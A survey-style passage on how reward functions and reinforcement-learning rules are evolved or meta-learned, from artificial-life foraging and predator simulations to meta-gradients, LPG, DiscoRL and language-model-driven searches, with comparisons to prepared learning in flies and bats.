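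Each agent's reward was its own earnings plus an intrinsic reward from a tiny neural network, whose weights were the genome. The network's inputs were the recent earnings of all five players, each kept as a running total that shrank by 2.5% per step before the newest reward was added. When every agent had its own reward network, and evolution scored that network by its owner's earnings, groups of randomly chosen agents did no better at Cleanup than agents without a reward network, and only moderately better at Harvest, because a network that made its owner generous helped the other players instead of its owner.

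Wang and her co-authors evolved policies and reward networks in two separate populations. In every game, five different policies used the same reward network. A policy's fitness was its own agent's score, while a reward network's fitness was the group's total score. A generous reward network could not lose out to selfish ones in the same game, because every agent in the game shared it. These groups did about as well as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. Giving each agent its own reward network also worked if the program matched cooperative agents with one another, but this required a reliable measure of who was cooperative.

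The evolved networks had only two hidden units, which made them partly interpretable. In Cleanup, the output weight of one unit had shrunk almost to zero, and Wang and colleagues interpret what remained as a simple liking for other agents' success. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. They speculate that this more complicated reward kept others from overexploiting the apples. The input weights were positive but otherwise arbitrary.

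These agents had exact data on how much the others had earned. As a next step, the paper proposes a noisier signal that agents would have to observe, such as a smile or frown. Agents would then also need some way to tell whether an expression goes with gain or loss.

### Birth and death instead of a score

In nature, animals that find enough food tend to breed and the rest tend to die, so inherited tastes become more or less common without anyone computing a fitness score. Ackley and Littman's creatures lived in a simulated world that worked this way. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) built a more recent one to study the rewards themselves, described in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*.

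Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled field in search of food. Each item of food adds one unit of energy. Resting costs 0.001 units per step, and moving at full force roughly triples that. Agents with more energy are more likely to have a child and less likely to die, although the risk of death also grows with age. A child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a mutated copy of its reward weights. It starts with an untrained neural network, so it has to learn to forage for itself. Its reward is

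r = w(food) × items eaten + 0.01 × w(movement) × force used.

The weights for food and movement both started near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs of the baseline world, and usually above 4 out of a maximum of 10. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy by penalizing effort, and strongly positive in two. The positive weights surprised Kanagawa and Doya, who suggest that rewarding movement gets young agents moving before they have found any food. An average agent lived 6,310 steps and updated its policy once every 1,024, so it had only about six opportunities to learn. With so few, a reward that arrives at every step could help enough to justify some wasted energy.

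They then changed the size of the field and the placing of the food:

| World | Average life, in steps | Evolved food reward | Evolved movement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| Larger field | 5,718 | Positive | As in the baseline, but slightly lower |
| Smaller field | 120,668 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
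| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | Little evolution | Little evolution |
| Food cluster that moves around | 6,794 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Rewards hardly evolved where food was easy to find, presumably because agents could thrive with almost any reward function. When food appeared in a moving cluster, survival was about as hard as in the baseline world, but the reward for movement evolved to be negative in every run. Kanagawa and Doya think that learning matters more when food is in a particular place, and that this favours rewards that encourage agents to save energy.

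In another version, a quarter of the food items were poisonous and took away energy (0.4 or 0.6 units; the paper gives both figures). Most runs nevertheless evolved a *positive* reward for eating poison. Agents with this reward learned to treat poison as good, and experience could not correct them because losing energy was not itself part of their reward. The populations still survived, since normal food was three times as common and carried a larger reward. The reward weight for a second kind of food, which supplied only 0.2 units of energy, could evolve to be either positive or negative. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that evolution reliably fixes one main reward, while less important ones vary. Mutations in their simulations are occasionally very large, which allows a weakly selected weight to vary widely.

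Selection can run for hundreds of generations in a world that contains something harmful without the agents acquiring a dislike of it, so a search can't be relied on to get valence right.

### Fear of predators, fondness for pits

Selection should be stronger if the harmful thing hunts the agents. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators, whose rewards also evolved. They gave all agents two more rewards based on what the agents saw, one proportional to the closeness of the nearest predator and the other to that of the nearest prey. In many prey, the weight on the predator reward evolved to between −40 and 0. At a weight of −20, an agent touching a predator loses 2 units of reward per step.

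When an evolved reward function gives the sight of a predator a negative weight, seeing one is punishing from birth. This helps because an agent can't learn from an encounter that kills it. The agent has a built-in dislike of the cue, which isn't prepared learning in the strict sense.

Most prey evolved fear in three of five runs. In the other two, most had a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. The two types coexisted in one run, where the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One lineage formed larger groups and mostly had a positive reward for seeing predators. The other, fearful lineage was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply, and it became the larger one between eight and nine million steps.

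Larger predator mouths, which made hunting easier, led prey to evolve stronger fear and a greater liking for other prey. With less food, more of the prey evolved to avoid company, perhaps because they could forage better alone. With more food, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, but Kanagawa and Doya used only 5 of 13 runs for this result because extinctions were frequent, and populations that die out may well have different rewards from those that survive.

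A final experiment replaced the predators with stationary pits. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, when it needed 20 to 30 to breed. The reward for seeing a pit evolved to be positive in all five reported runs. Food had piled up around the pits, and a well-fed agent could survive three or four falls, so going near them was beneficial on balance despite the danger. An evolved reward for a cue reflects everything that tends to come with the cue, including things a designer might not have noticed.

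### Mothers who pass on their experience

Changes in the reward function from parent to child can depend on the mother's life instead of being random, as in Bailey's (2025) *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*. His agents, called Ents, eat plants, breed and pick up objects in a simulated ecosystem. Their initial reward weights include 1 for offspring, 0.3 for food, 0.3 for picking up a coin and −1 for pain. All Ents share one policy, which keeps learning from their combined experience.

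An Ent inherits its mother's weights and a set of expectations for how much of each kind of reward it should have collected by a certain age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares her totals with these expectations. If she has received more coin reward than expected, her child gets a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If she has received less, both go down. The steps have a fixed size, and the weight for pain never changes.

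By itself, this rule would only push children toward whatever their mothers happened to get a lot of. It becomes useful because some mothers have more children than others. Coins are worthless and take time to collect, so once they are plentiful, Ents that collect many of them tend to have fewer children. More of the next generation then comes from mothers who collected few coins, and the average coin weight falls.

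Bailey tested this by slowly flooding the world with coins. With the original policy and no learning, populations always died out when 50 or more coins arrived every ten seconds. Learning with a fixed reward function delayed the collapse but never prevented it, since the Ents went on learning to get more of the same rewards. When the weights could change, 18 of 22 populations survived supplies far above that level. In other runs, he made coins beneficial or harmful:

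| Effect of a coin | Final coin weight | Final food weight | Populations that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03–0.04 | 0.32 | 18 of 22 |
| Small gain in energy and fertility | 1.0 | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |
| Large gain | 1.0 | 0.13 | 6 of 6 |
| Small loss | 0.01 | 0.24 | 9 of 12 |
| Large loss | – | – | 0 of 12 |

The weight for beneficial coins reached the maximum allowed, and the weight for food fell because the Ents could live largely on coins. The weight for harmful coins fell to about zero, so the survivors found picking up poison neither rewarding nor punishing in itself. The Ents in the last row faced both a faster increase in supply and a stronger poison, so it is unclear which of the two killed them.

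The weights can also adapt to something new. Ents that had never encountered coins started with a coin weight of 0.001, which stayed near zero when coins were useless and rose to the maximum when they were beneficial. This took about 15,000 seconds, or 75 times an Ent's initial maximum lifespan, so the adaptation occurs across a population and is much too slow to help an individual. It worked only because the reward function already had a term for coins. Bailey discusses having the program add terms by itself when something surprising appears, but he has not built this.

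### Language models as a source of mutations

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, return to evolving whole programs. Random edits usually break a program or make it incoherent, so they have a large language model write the new versions. One copy of the model, the Planner, receives data on the current population, chooses up to three parents for each child, and describes a new objective in words. Another copy, the Mutator, turns the description into a reward function in Python. The system rejects code that does not run.

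Selection does not require the designer to specify a task. The system trains a separate policy on each reward program, then scores every policy on every program. A program survives only if the policy trained on it gets the highest score on it and also beats random behaviour. For example, if a policy trained to run forward balances better than the policy trained to balance, the balancing program is eliminated. This favours objectives that an agent can learn and that no other objective in the population teaches better, regardless of whether they are useful to people.

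In a simulated running body called Cheetah, the system produced rewards for galloping backward, crawling low and jumping on the spot. In a card world with no built-in goal, early programs rewarded putting cards in ascending order, and later ones added equal spacing, prime numbers and divisibility. Across four environments, the final policies were about 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the Planner. Each version's diversity score depends on its own reward programs, so a test on shared tasks is a better comparison. Bolouri and colleagues ran such a test by freezing 15 policies from each version and training a controller to switch between them on ten new card tasks. After 10,000 episodes, the controller with the Habitats policies won 62% of its comparisons with policies that had trained on the task itself for 20,000 episodes. The controller with policies from the version without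 the Planner won 53%. These episode counts exclude the computation used to evolve the policies.

In Habitats, the language model proposes what to reward, so the quality of the search depends partly on the model. In the card world, Gemini 4 Argon gave 62% more diversity than Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash gave less than 3.5 Flash. Evolution probably did not discover backward galloping in the way it discovered fear of predators, because the Planner had already specified a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop" and selection tested whether an agent could learn it.

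### What one can read in an evolved reward

Anyone who knows Python can see what a function like *The Sorting Table* rewards, which is much harder with the weights of Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks. But the code does not show what an agent will learn from it. A policy trained on one card program, *The Composite Arithmetic Solver*, outscored several specialist policies on their own objectives and temporarily eliminated much of the population's variety. The researchers found this by testing the policies on one another's rewards.

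Weights attached to named events are also easy to interpret, within limits. Only their relative sizes matter, since rescaling every reward by the same positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's plots scale the three weights to add up to one at each moment, so they show that novelty came first but not whether the intrinsic rewards were large enough to matter relative to the task reward.

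Even when an evolved reward is clearly positive or negative, its sign can mislead about whether something is good for the agent. When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators large mouths, most runs evolved a negative reward for eating prey, even though the predators needed prey to survive. This is probably because greedy predators eat all the prey and then starve, as happened in one run where the reward for eating had been high.

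Bailey argues that one generally cannot infer the goal that evolved rewards serve from the rewards themselves. He imagines a population in which the weight for eating rises to its maximum and all others fall. This could happen because food matters most for survival, or mainly because eating so much deprives a competing species that would otherwise have crowded the population out. Only experiments on the world could tell the two explanations apart. A positive evolved weight on smiles would raise the same question. It would show that agents that liked smiles had done well, perhaps because smiles meant approval, or perhaps because smiling people tended to stand near the food.

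## Learning rewards and learning rules by gradient

An evolutionary search may take hundreds of lifetimes to find that one weight in a reward function should be higher. If the agent learns by small, differentiable steps, a program can find this faster by calculating how a slightly different reward would have changed what the agent learned, and how that would have changed its score. The result is a *meta-gradient*, the derivative of later performance with respect to a reward or learning-rule parameter, taken through the agent's learning. It gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter at once, so the reward function can be a neural network with many thousands of weights.

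### Differentiating one step of learning

Sorg, Lewis and Singh had adjusted rewards by gradient in 2010, but only for agents that plan. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived the calculation for agents that learn. Their agent has policy parameters θ and intrinsic reward parameters η. It learns by *policy gradient*, which makes an action more likely if a lot of reward followed it. After action *a* in state *s*, the update is

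θ′ = θ + α G ∇θ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action, α is the step size, and ∇θ is the derivative with respect to θ. *G* is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, counting both the task reward and λ times the intrinsic reward.

The reward parameters have a different objective, which is to raise the task return *J*. This leaves out the intrinsic reward, so η can affect *J* only by changing the policy. The chain rule then gives

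∇η J = ∇θ′ J × ∇η θ′.

The first factor is how the task return depends on the new policy, and the second is how the new policy depended on the reward. The task reward does not depend on η, and the method treats the old θ as fixed, so only the intrinsic part of the update remains:

∇η θ′ = αλ × [discounted sum of ∇η r(intrinsic)] × ∇θ log π(a | s).

The program multiplies the two factors and moves η in the direction of the product, with step size β. Strictly, computing the first factor requires a new episode with the new policy. To avoid running one, Zheng and his co-authors reuse the old episode and correct for the difference between the old and new action probabilities.

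Here is one step with invented numbers. An agent turns left or right, and the episode ends. Turning right earns 1 point of task reward, and turning left earns nothing. The policy has one parameter, θ, and turns right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The agent also receives an intrinsic reward of η for turning right. Both θ and η start at zero, so p = 0.5. α, β and λ are all 1, and the example uses the average update to remove the effect of chance.

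1. The agent's expected total reward is p(1 + η). Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 + η) = 0.25, so θ′ = 0.25, and the probability of turning right rises to 0.562.
2. A slightly higher η would have raised θ′ by p(1 − p) = 0.25 times as much.
3. The task return now equals the new probability, and its slope with respect to θ′ is 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246.
4. The meta-gradient is 0.246 × 0.25 = 0.062, so η rises from 0 to 0.062.

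The agent now gets a small bonus for turning right, which makes its next policy step about 6% larger. If turning right had lost the agent a point, the same steps would have given η = −0.062. The sign of the intrinsic reward comes from the task reward, and with no task reward the meta-gradient would be zero. The method therefore can't learn to assign a positive reward to a smile without a task reward to learn from.

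In an example this small, the intrinsic reward only repeats what the task reward already teaches. It is more useful when the task reward comes late, because the agent can receive intrinsic reward for the steps that led to it. Zheng and his co-authors tested this on five simulated robot bodies that received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The intrinsic reward helped four and hurt the fifth. In a harder version, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, while the task reward trained only the intrinsic reward. Three bodies did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one better.

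They also added learned rewards to a standard agent on 15 Atari video games. The agent improved on all 15, by more than ten percent on nine. But they tried 24 combinations of two extra settings and plotted the best results, while the agent without learned rewards kept its default settings. Tuning may therefore explain some of the advantage.

### Rewards trained over whole lifetimes

The 2018 method asks only whether the intrinsic reward improved the very next version of the policy. Exploration often fails that test, because its benefits may come many episodes later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, went back to Singh and colleagues' set-up, in which only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. Its score is the *lifetime return*, the discounted task reward over all the episodes of a life. The meta-gradient keeps its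 earlier form,

∇η J = 𝔼[G(life) × ∇θ log π(a | s) × ∇η θ],

except that θ is now the product of many updates and *G* extends to the end of the agent's life. Differentiating through thousands of updates is infeasible, so the program goes back only a limited number and uses a second network to estimate how much task reward the rest of the lifetime will bring.

The reward function is a recurrent network, which has memory. It receives the whole history of the agent's lifetime, including the task rewards, so the reward it gives for an object can depend on what that object did in earlier episodes. The policy learns only from the reward this network produces.

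The clearest experiment is a grid world with three objects, A, B and C. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These values stay fixed for life. B is never worth collecting, but an agent can find out whether A or C is better only by trying both. The learned reward encouraged new agents to visit A and C in the first few episodes and then to keep returning to the better one. It discouraged visits to B throughout.

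In another world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back there. Hand-designed curiosity bonuses also made agents explore, but the agents kept exploring after they had found the goal. The designers of the foraging bird had put a bonus for neglected actions into the search, which left doubt about whether curiosity would emerge without one. Here, nobody supplied a novelty term, and curiosity emerged because it raised the lifetime return. The researchers did choose worlds in which exploration pays, and they gave the network the history it needed to recognize a new place. Without that history, performance fell sharply.

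In a third world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current behaviour. This made the policy favour that behaviour less strongly, so the agent adapted faster after the swap, which a fixed preference for an object could not have achieved.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the reward function to new kinds of agents. Some had their left and right actions and their up and down actions reversed, some could also move diagonally, and others used Q-learning instead of the original agents' actor-critic method, which combines a policy with a value estimate. The reward helped all of them because it depends on what happens in the world, not on particular actions. For comparison, the researchers tested two methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward. One of these, RL², did better than the learned reward when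 the actions were unchanged, since its agents had already learned how to move around. Both policy methods did badly when the actions were reversed.

### From a learned reward to a learned rule

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the rule that turns reward into learning. The same gradient can train the rule itself. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced it with a neural network called Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG, which works as follows:

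1. The agent acts for 20 steps. In each state, it produces action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers, *y*, that has no assigned meaning.
2. LPG reads these steps from last to first. For each step, it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and *y* for the current and next states.
3. It outputs a number for how much more or less likely the action should become, and a target for *y*.
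4. The agent adjusts its own network accordingly. After several such updates, a meta-gradient changes LPG in the direction that would have given the agents a higher return.

A standard agent would use *y* to store a value estimate. LPG had to learn a use for *y*, and the one it learned was similar. Large entries in *y* spread outward from rewarding places, and a small network could recover the true values from *y* almost as well as from a conventional value estimate. A network could also recover values for shorter time horizons from *y*, which a single value estimate does not allow.

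The training environments were 15 toy problems, mostly small grids with good and bad objects. LPG beat a standard hand-designed method, A2C, on most of them. Agents that learned with LPG also exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games, although LPG did worse than A2C on Atari overall. Adding toy problems with delayed rewards to the training set markedly improved the Atari results. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, automatically generated grid worlds on which the rule being trained did badly compared with a reference method. The resulting rule, trained only on grid worlds, was significantly better than LPG on Atari. A learned rule takes its biases from the problems in its training set, so choosing those problems is a design decision much like choosing the reward terms in an evolutionary search.

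### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its rule, DiscoRL, is again a network that takes an agent's rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent. According to Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, the agent produces action probabilities, 600 numbers without a preset meaning, predictions that depend on the chosen action, and a value estimate. The rule has one memory for the stretch of experience it is processing and another that lasts for the agent's whole life.

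They trained a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, using many agents that played in parallel and shared the rule. A second version, Disco103, added the ProcGen and DMLab-30 games. Each agent's life lasted 20 to 200 million steps, and training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialized processor cores (Gaspard, 2026, *GREMLIN*). Some of the 600 numbers came to predict large upcoming rewards, and others how uncertain the policy was about to become.

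Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The best evidence of its generality comes from games it had not trained on. The Disco57 version did well on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both Disco57 and Disco103 did well on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Disco103's Atari results are weaker evidence because Atari was in its training set.

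It does not win everywhere. Gaspard tested Disco103 with small agents that read a few numbers or the game's memory instead of the screen, and gave each agent 4 million steps. He compared it with DQN, a well-known hand-designed method from 2015, and with a rule of his own called GREMLIN. He trained GREMLIN by the DiscoRL procedure on sixteen games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. These are the average final scores of five agents:

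| Task | GREMLIN before training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of the six tasks. Its designers had developed it with larger agents, images and far longer lives, so these results test how well the rule works outside those conditions and don't refute the original results. GREMLIN improved on its untrained version in every task, even though humans designed only a general recipe for its training games. But it came from a single training run, and on Space Invaders two of its five agents did worse than those with the untrained rule.

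Luo tested what Disco103's lifelong memory does in Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball. Disco103 learned well when he multiplied all the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand, but when he kept wiping the memory, it learned well only with multipliers of one or more. The memory apparently lets the rule adjust to the size of the rewards it encounters. Luo also changed tasks partway through an agent's life. When he swapped the signs of the rewards, agents with Disco103 and agents with A2C both recovered almost completely. When he reversed what the agents saw, those with Disco103 again recovered almost completely, while those with A2C reached only about a third of the best possible score. Disco103 evidently doesn't fix in advance which events are good, since it takes the sign of the reward as given.

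### Searching over building blocks and programs

A neural network used as a learning rule is flexible but hard to interpret. Other researchers search over rules written as formulas or code. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, evolved the formula that measures the error in an agent's estimates. Starting from scratch, their search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, which uses prediction error to correct a value estimate, as Q-learning does.

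Language models have since made it practical to search over whole programs. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write and recombine complete update rules. They banned the standard ingredients, including temporal-difference errors, to see whether the search would find something different. Each candidate was tested in 25 full training runs, five on each of five tasks, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. The best rules learn a model of the world and use short plans to train the policy.

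One of these rules scored 248 on a swimming task, against 95 for the popular method PPO, but only 1,604 on a walking task, where another standard method, SAC, scored 4,595. These are the best scores reached during each training run, and performance often fell afterwards. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which also uses language models to evolve algorithms, reports a median gain of 39.8% over its own version of SAC on 17 tasks. Some of the largest gains are uncertain. On an object-pushing task, for example, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, with a standard deviation of 1,875.

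Language models can also search for reward functions. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a set of simple checks, such as whether an answer was correct, had the right format or met part of the goal. The model combined these into a reward function by choosing weights and operations. A second model then trained on that reward, and its score on held-out problems became the reward for the first. This produced the best results to date on two benchmarks of household and science tasks. The method only approximates a meta-gradient, by trying out reward functions and reinforcing the choices that led to high scores. Despite its name, it does not differentiate through the second model's learning. As in the evolutionary searches, the researchers chose the components from which the reward functions were built.

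### Do any of these rules prefer some cues to others?

LPG cannot build in a bias toward particular kinds of cue, because it receives the probability of the action taken but not the action itself or the agent's observations. If a taste and a light come with the same rewards and the agent currently makes the same predictions about both, LPG sets the same targets for both. The agent's predictions cannot serve as a label for the cue either, because each agent starts with a different random network. The same argument applies to DiscoRL, which also works from rewards, actions and predictions.

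Oh and colleagues deliberately left observations out of LPG's inputs so that it would work in very different environments and not overfit to the training ones. They add that this makes it hard for the rule to pick up biases from its training environments, which a rule with prepared learning would need to do.

Agents that use such a rule may still learn about some cues faster than others. For example, a bright light that changes hundreds of pixels can shift a network's output more than a dim one. But that difference comes from the agent's network and its inputs, so it would not reverse when the consequence changed, just as the α of the Rescorla-Wagner rule would not. LPG receives the reward, so it could also have learned to respond more strongly to losses than to gains. In several of its training worlds, collecting a bad object could end the episode, while collecting a good one could not.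 Oh and colleagues analysed what the predictions mean, but not whether the rule learns faster from losses.

The lifetime reward function is a better candidate because it receives the state, including which object the agent has reached. It contains at least one bias about a specific cue, a penalty for B, but this is built in and is not a readiness to learn. The network does learn about A and C from experience, and it might need fewer visits to learn about one than the other, but Zheng and colleagues did not compare the speeds. The programs that language models write can also read observations. However, Sygkounas and colleagues scored every program on five tasks as different as balancing a pole and making a body run, so a preference for any one cue would hardly have raised a program's score.

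The direct test of prepared learning would be the crossed design of the rat experiment, in which each cue is paired with each consequence. Luo changed the size and sign of the rewards and what the agents saw, while Gaspard and Sygkounas and colleagues compared scores on whole tasks. Such experiments can show that an agent learns well with a given rule, but not that it links a cue to one consequence faster than to another.

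### How an outer loop could set associability

Two older methods that Oh and colleagues cite come closer to what prepared learning requires. In 1992, Richard Sutton published a way to adjust a separate learning rate for each input by gradient descent. In 2018, Thomas Miconi, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley trained networks in which every connection has its own *plasticity*, which sets how much experience changes the connection's strength. Suppose such a network has one input for taste and one for light, and separate outputs for expected illness and expected shock. The plasticities of its four connections would then set the associability of each cue with each outcome.

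This example, again with invented numbers, shows how an outer loop could fill in part of that table. Taste and light each come before an outcome worth +1 or −1. At the start of each lifetime, a separate coin toss for each cue decides whether it signals a good or a bad outcome. For the rest of that lifetime, the taste predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time and the light 60%. The agent starts with a value of zero for both cues, experiences each once, and must then predict the average reward that follows each one.

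With a learning rate of α, one outcome *r* moves the cue's value from 0 to αr. The true average is +m or −m, where m = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the taste and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2 for the light. Averaged over many lifetimes, the squared error of the prediction is

α² − 2αm² + m²,

and its derivative with respect to α is 2α − 2m². This is a very simple meta-gradient. It is zero at α = m², so the best rate is 0.81 for the taste and 0.04 for the light. If both rates start at 0.5 and the outer loop moves each by a quarter of the derivative at every step, they separate quickly:

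| Outer-loop step | Rate for taste | Rate for light |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Eventually | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The agent starts with no preference for either cue, since each is good in half of all lifetimes, but it learns quickly about the one that was reliable in its predecessors' lives. If an agent can tell illness from shock, the outer loop could set a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and outcome. If taste reliably preceded illness and light reliably preceded shock, the same calculation would give high rates to those two pairs and low rates to the other two.

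The result changes if the taste is bad in every lifetime. An outer loop that can also set the starting value will then do best with a value of −0.9 and a learning rate of zero, because the agent's estimate is right from the start and updating it after any single outcome could only make it worse. Here meta-learning has produced fixed behaviour. In *Learning not to Learn*, Robert Lange and Henning Sprekeler examined when meta-learning produces fixed behaviour and when it produces learning. They found that fixed behaviour can also be best when learning would help in principle but life is too short for the agent to benefit. Similarly, Sorg's fishing agent did better to stick to worms unless it had a long life.

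An outer loop therefore favours fast learning about a cue only if the cue's meaning varies between lifetimes but stays fairly stable within each one, and if the agent has time to use what it learns. Fixed behaviour becomes a disadvantage when the world changes. An agent with a learning rate of zero would keep avoiding the taste after it had become harmless, no matter how often the agent encountered it.

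## When a built-in bias toward certain cues pays

Biologists have long explained animals' learning biases by how reliable each cue was over many generations, and an outer loop would produce biases in much the same way. They usually found a bias first and then imagined a past in which it would have been useful. The biologist Aimee Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news service, that such explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". In 2014 she and David Stephens published a test in which they first set how reliable two cues would be and then let fruit flies evolve.

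### Forty generations of flies

They began by asking when an animal should learn at all. Suppose a fly can lay its eggs at two kinds of site, and the eggs survive at only one of them. A fixed preference is right whenever the preferred site is the good one in that generation, while learning is right whenever the fly's experience correctly predicts where its eggs will survive. If the same site is best in 80% of generations and experience is right 70% of the time, the fixed preference does better; if the figures are swapped, learning does. In the dissertation *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, Dunlap (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) varied both factors over 30 generations of flies and found that their combination determined whether learning evolved.

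Prepared learning needs at least two cues to choose between. The key variable in the 2014 model is how reliably each cue has predicted the result of an action over the generations. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. A fly tastes quinine, a bitter chemical, at one site, and later has to avoid sites of that kind. The sites differ in colour and odour. A reliable cue always points to the right site and an unreliable one does so half the time. A fly that has learned equally about both cues picks at random when they disagree. These are the chances of a correct choice:

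| The fly learns about | Only colour reliable | Both reliable | Neither reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Odour | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both equally | 75% | 100% | 50% |

When only colour is reliable, learning about odour is harmful because it sometimes overrides the colour cue. Selection should then slow learning about odour as well as speed up learning about colour. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add that how often the situation arises also matters. If only one fly in a hundred ever met quinine, raising its chance of a correct choice from 75% to 100% would improve the average fly's success by a quarter of a percentage point.

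Gerald Carter's *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) describes an experiment in which ten populations of flies evolved for 40 generations in each of four worlds. Eggs laid at the kind of site paired with quinine would not survive. In the first world, colour always indicated quinine and odour was only half as reliable. In the second, the cues swapped roles. Both cues were reliable in the third world and unreliable in the fourth. Where only odour was reliable, the flies became more sensitive to the link between odour and quinine and less sensitive to the one between colour and quinine. Where only colour was reliable, they learned better about colour.

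As Stephens explains in *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), the researchers created environments and checked whether these produced selection in the predicted direction. They did not breed flies selected for the learning ability they wanted. In effect, they ran an outer loop with living animals, with egg survival as the fitness function.

However, quinine was the only consequence used, so the flies may have become quicker to link odour with quinine in particular, or to learn about odour in general. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a higher α for odour would be enough to produce the result. A crossed test like Garcia and Koelling's, with a second consequence, could distinguish these explanations.

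The same uncertainty affects Carter's comparison of two bat species. The flower bat *Glossophaga soricina* may return to one flower 30 times in a night, and it learns where food is almost at once. When researchers put food behind one of two very different shapes and kept swapping their positions, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time, and they forgot what they had learned when tested in a new room. An insect-eating Natterer's bat accidentally slid into a round white bowl of mealworms and attacked that bowl 101 times over the next hour. In a later study, four more Natterer's bats learned shapes readily. Flowers stay in one place while insects move, which would explain why the flower bat relies on location and the Natterer's bat on shape.

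Both bats were learning about food. Carter suggests also testing how they learn about danger, since an insect-eating bat might be slow to learn that a place contains food but quick to learn that it is a good place to hide. If so, its bias would depend on the consequence, as the rats' did.

### Ten options, some of them deadly

A fly survives its first taste of quinine, even if it then lays its eggs in the wrong place, but some mistakes kill an animal before it can learn anything. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated this problem with a population of 100 agents that repeatedly chose among ten options, which could stand for foods or feeding places.

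Each option gives a reward between 0 and 20. Up to seven options are deadly, and an agent that picks a deadly option has a 50% chance of dying. If it survives, it still receives the reward, so a deadly option can look excellent to an agent that has survived it. In some simulations the rewards stay the same, and in others the program redraws one from time to time.

The agents learn by the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.3. Every option starts with a learned value of 10, which is the average reward. Each agent also inherits ten numbers, one for each option, which the program adds to the learned values when the agent chooses. If *Q* is the learned value and *P* the inherited preference, the probability of choosing option *i* is

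e^(Qᵢ + Pᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(Qⱼ + Pⱼ).

The preferences begin at zero and change by mutation. Whenever agents die, the survivors produce enough children to replace them, and the survivors that have collected the most reward are the most likely parents. Agents also have a 2% chance of dying from other causes at each step, so even in a safe world the average life lasts about 50 steps.

Two other genes switch on social learning. An agent with *observational learning* watches one other agent at each step and learns from that agent's reward as if it were its own. If the other agent dies, the observer treats the death as a reward of −1,000. An agent with *parental learning* starts life with its parent's learned values instead of the usual starting values of 10. Neither kind of learning carries a penalty or introduces errors, which Lindström and colleagues describe as a best case for social learning.

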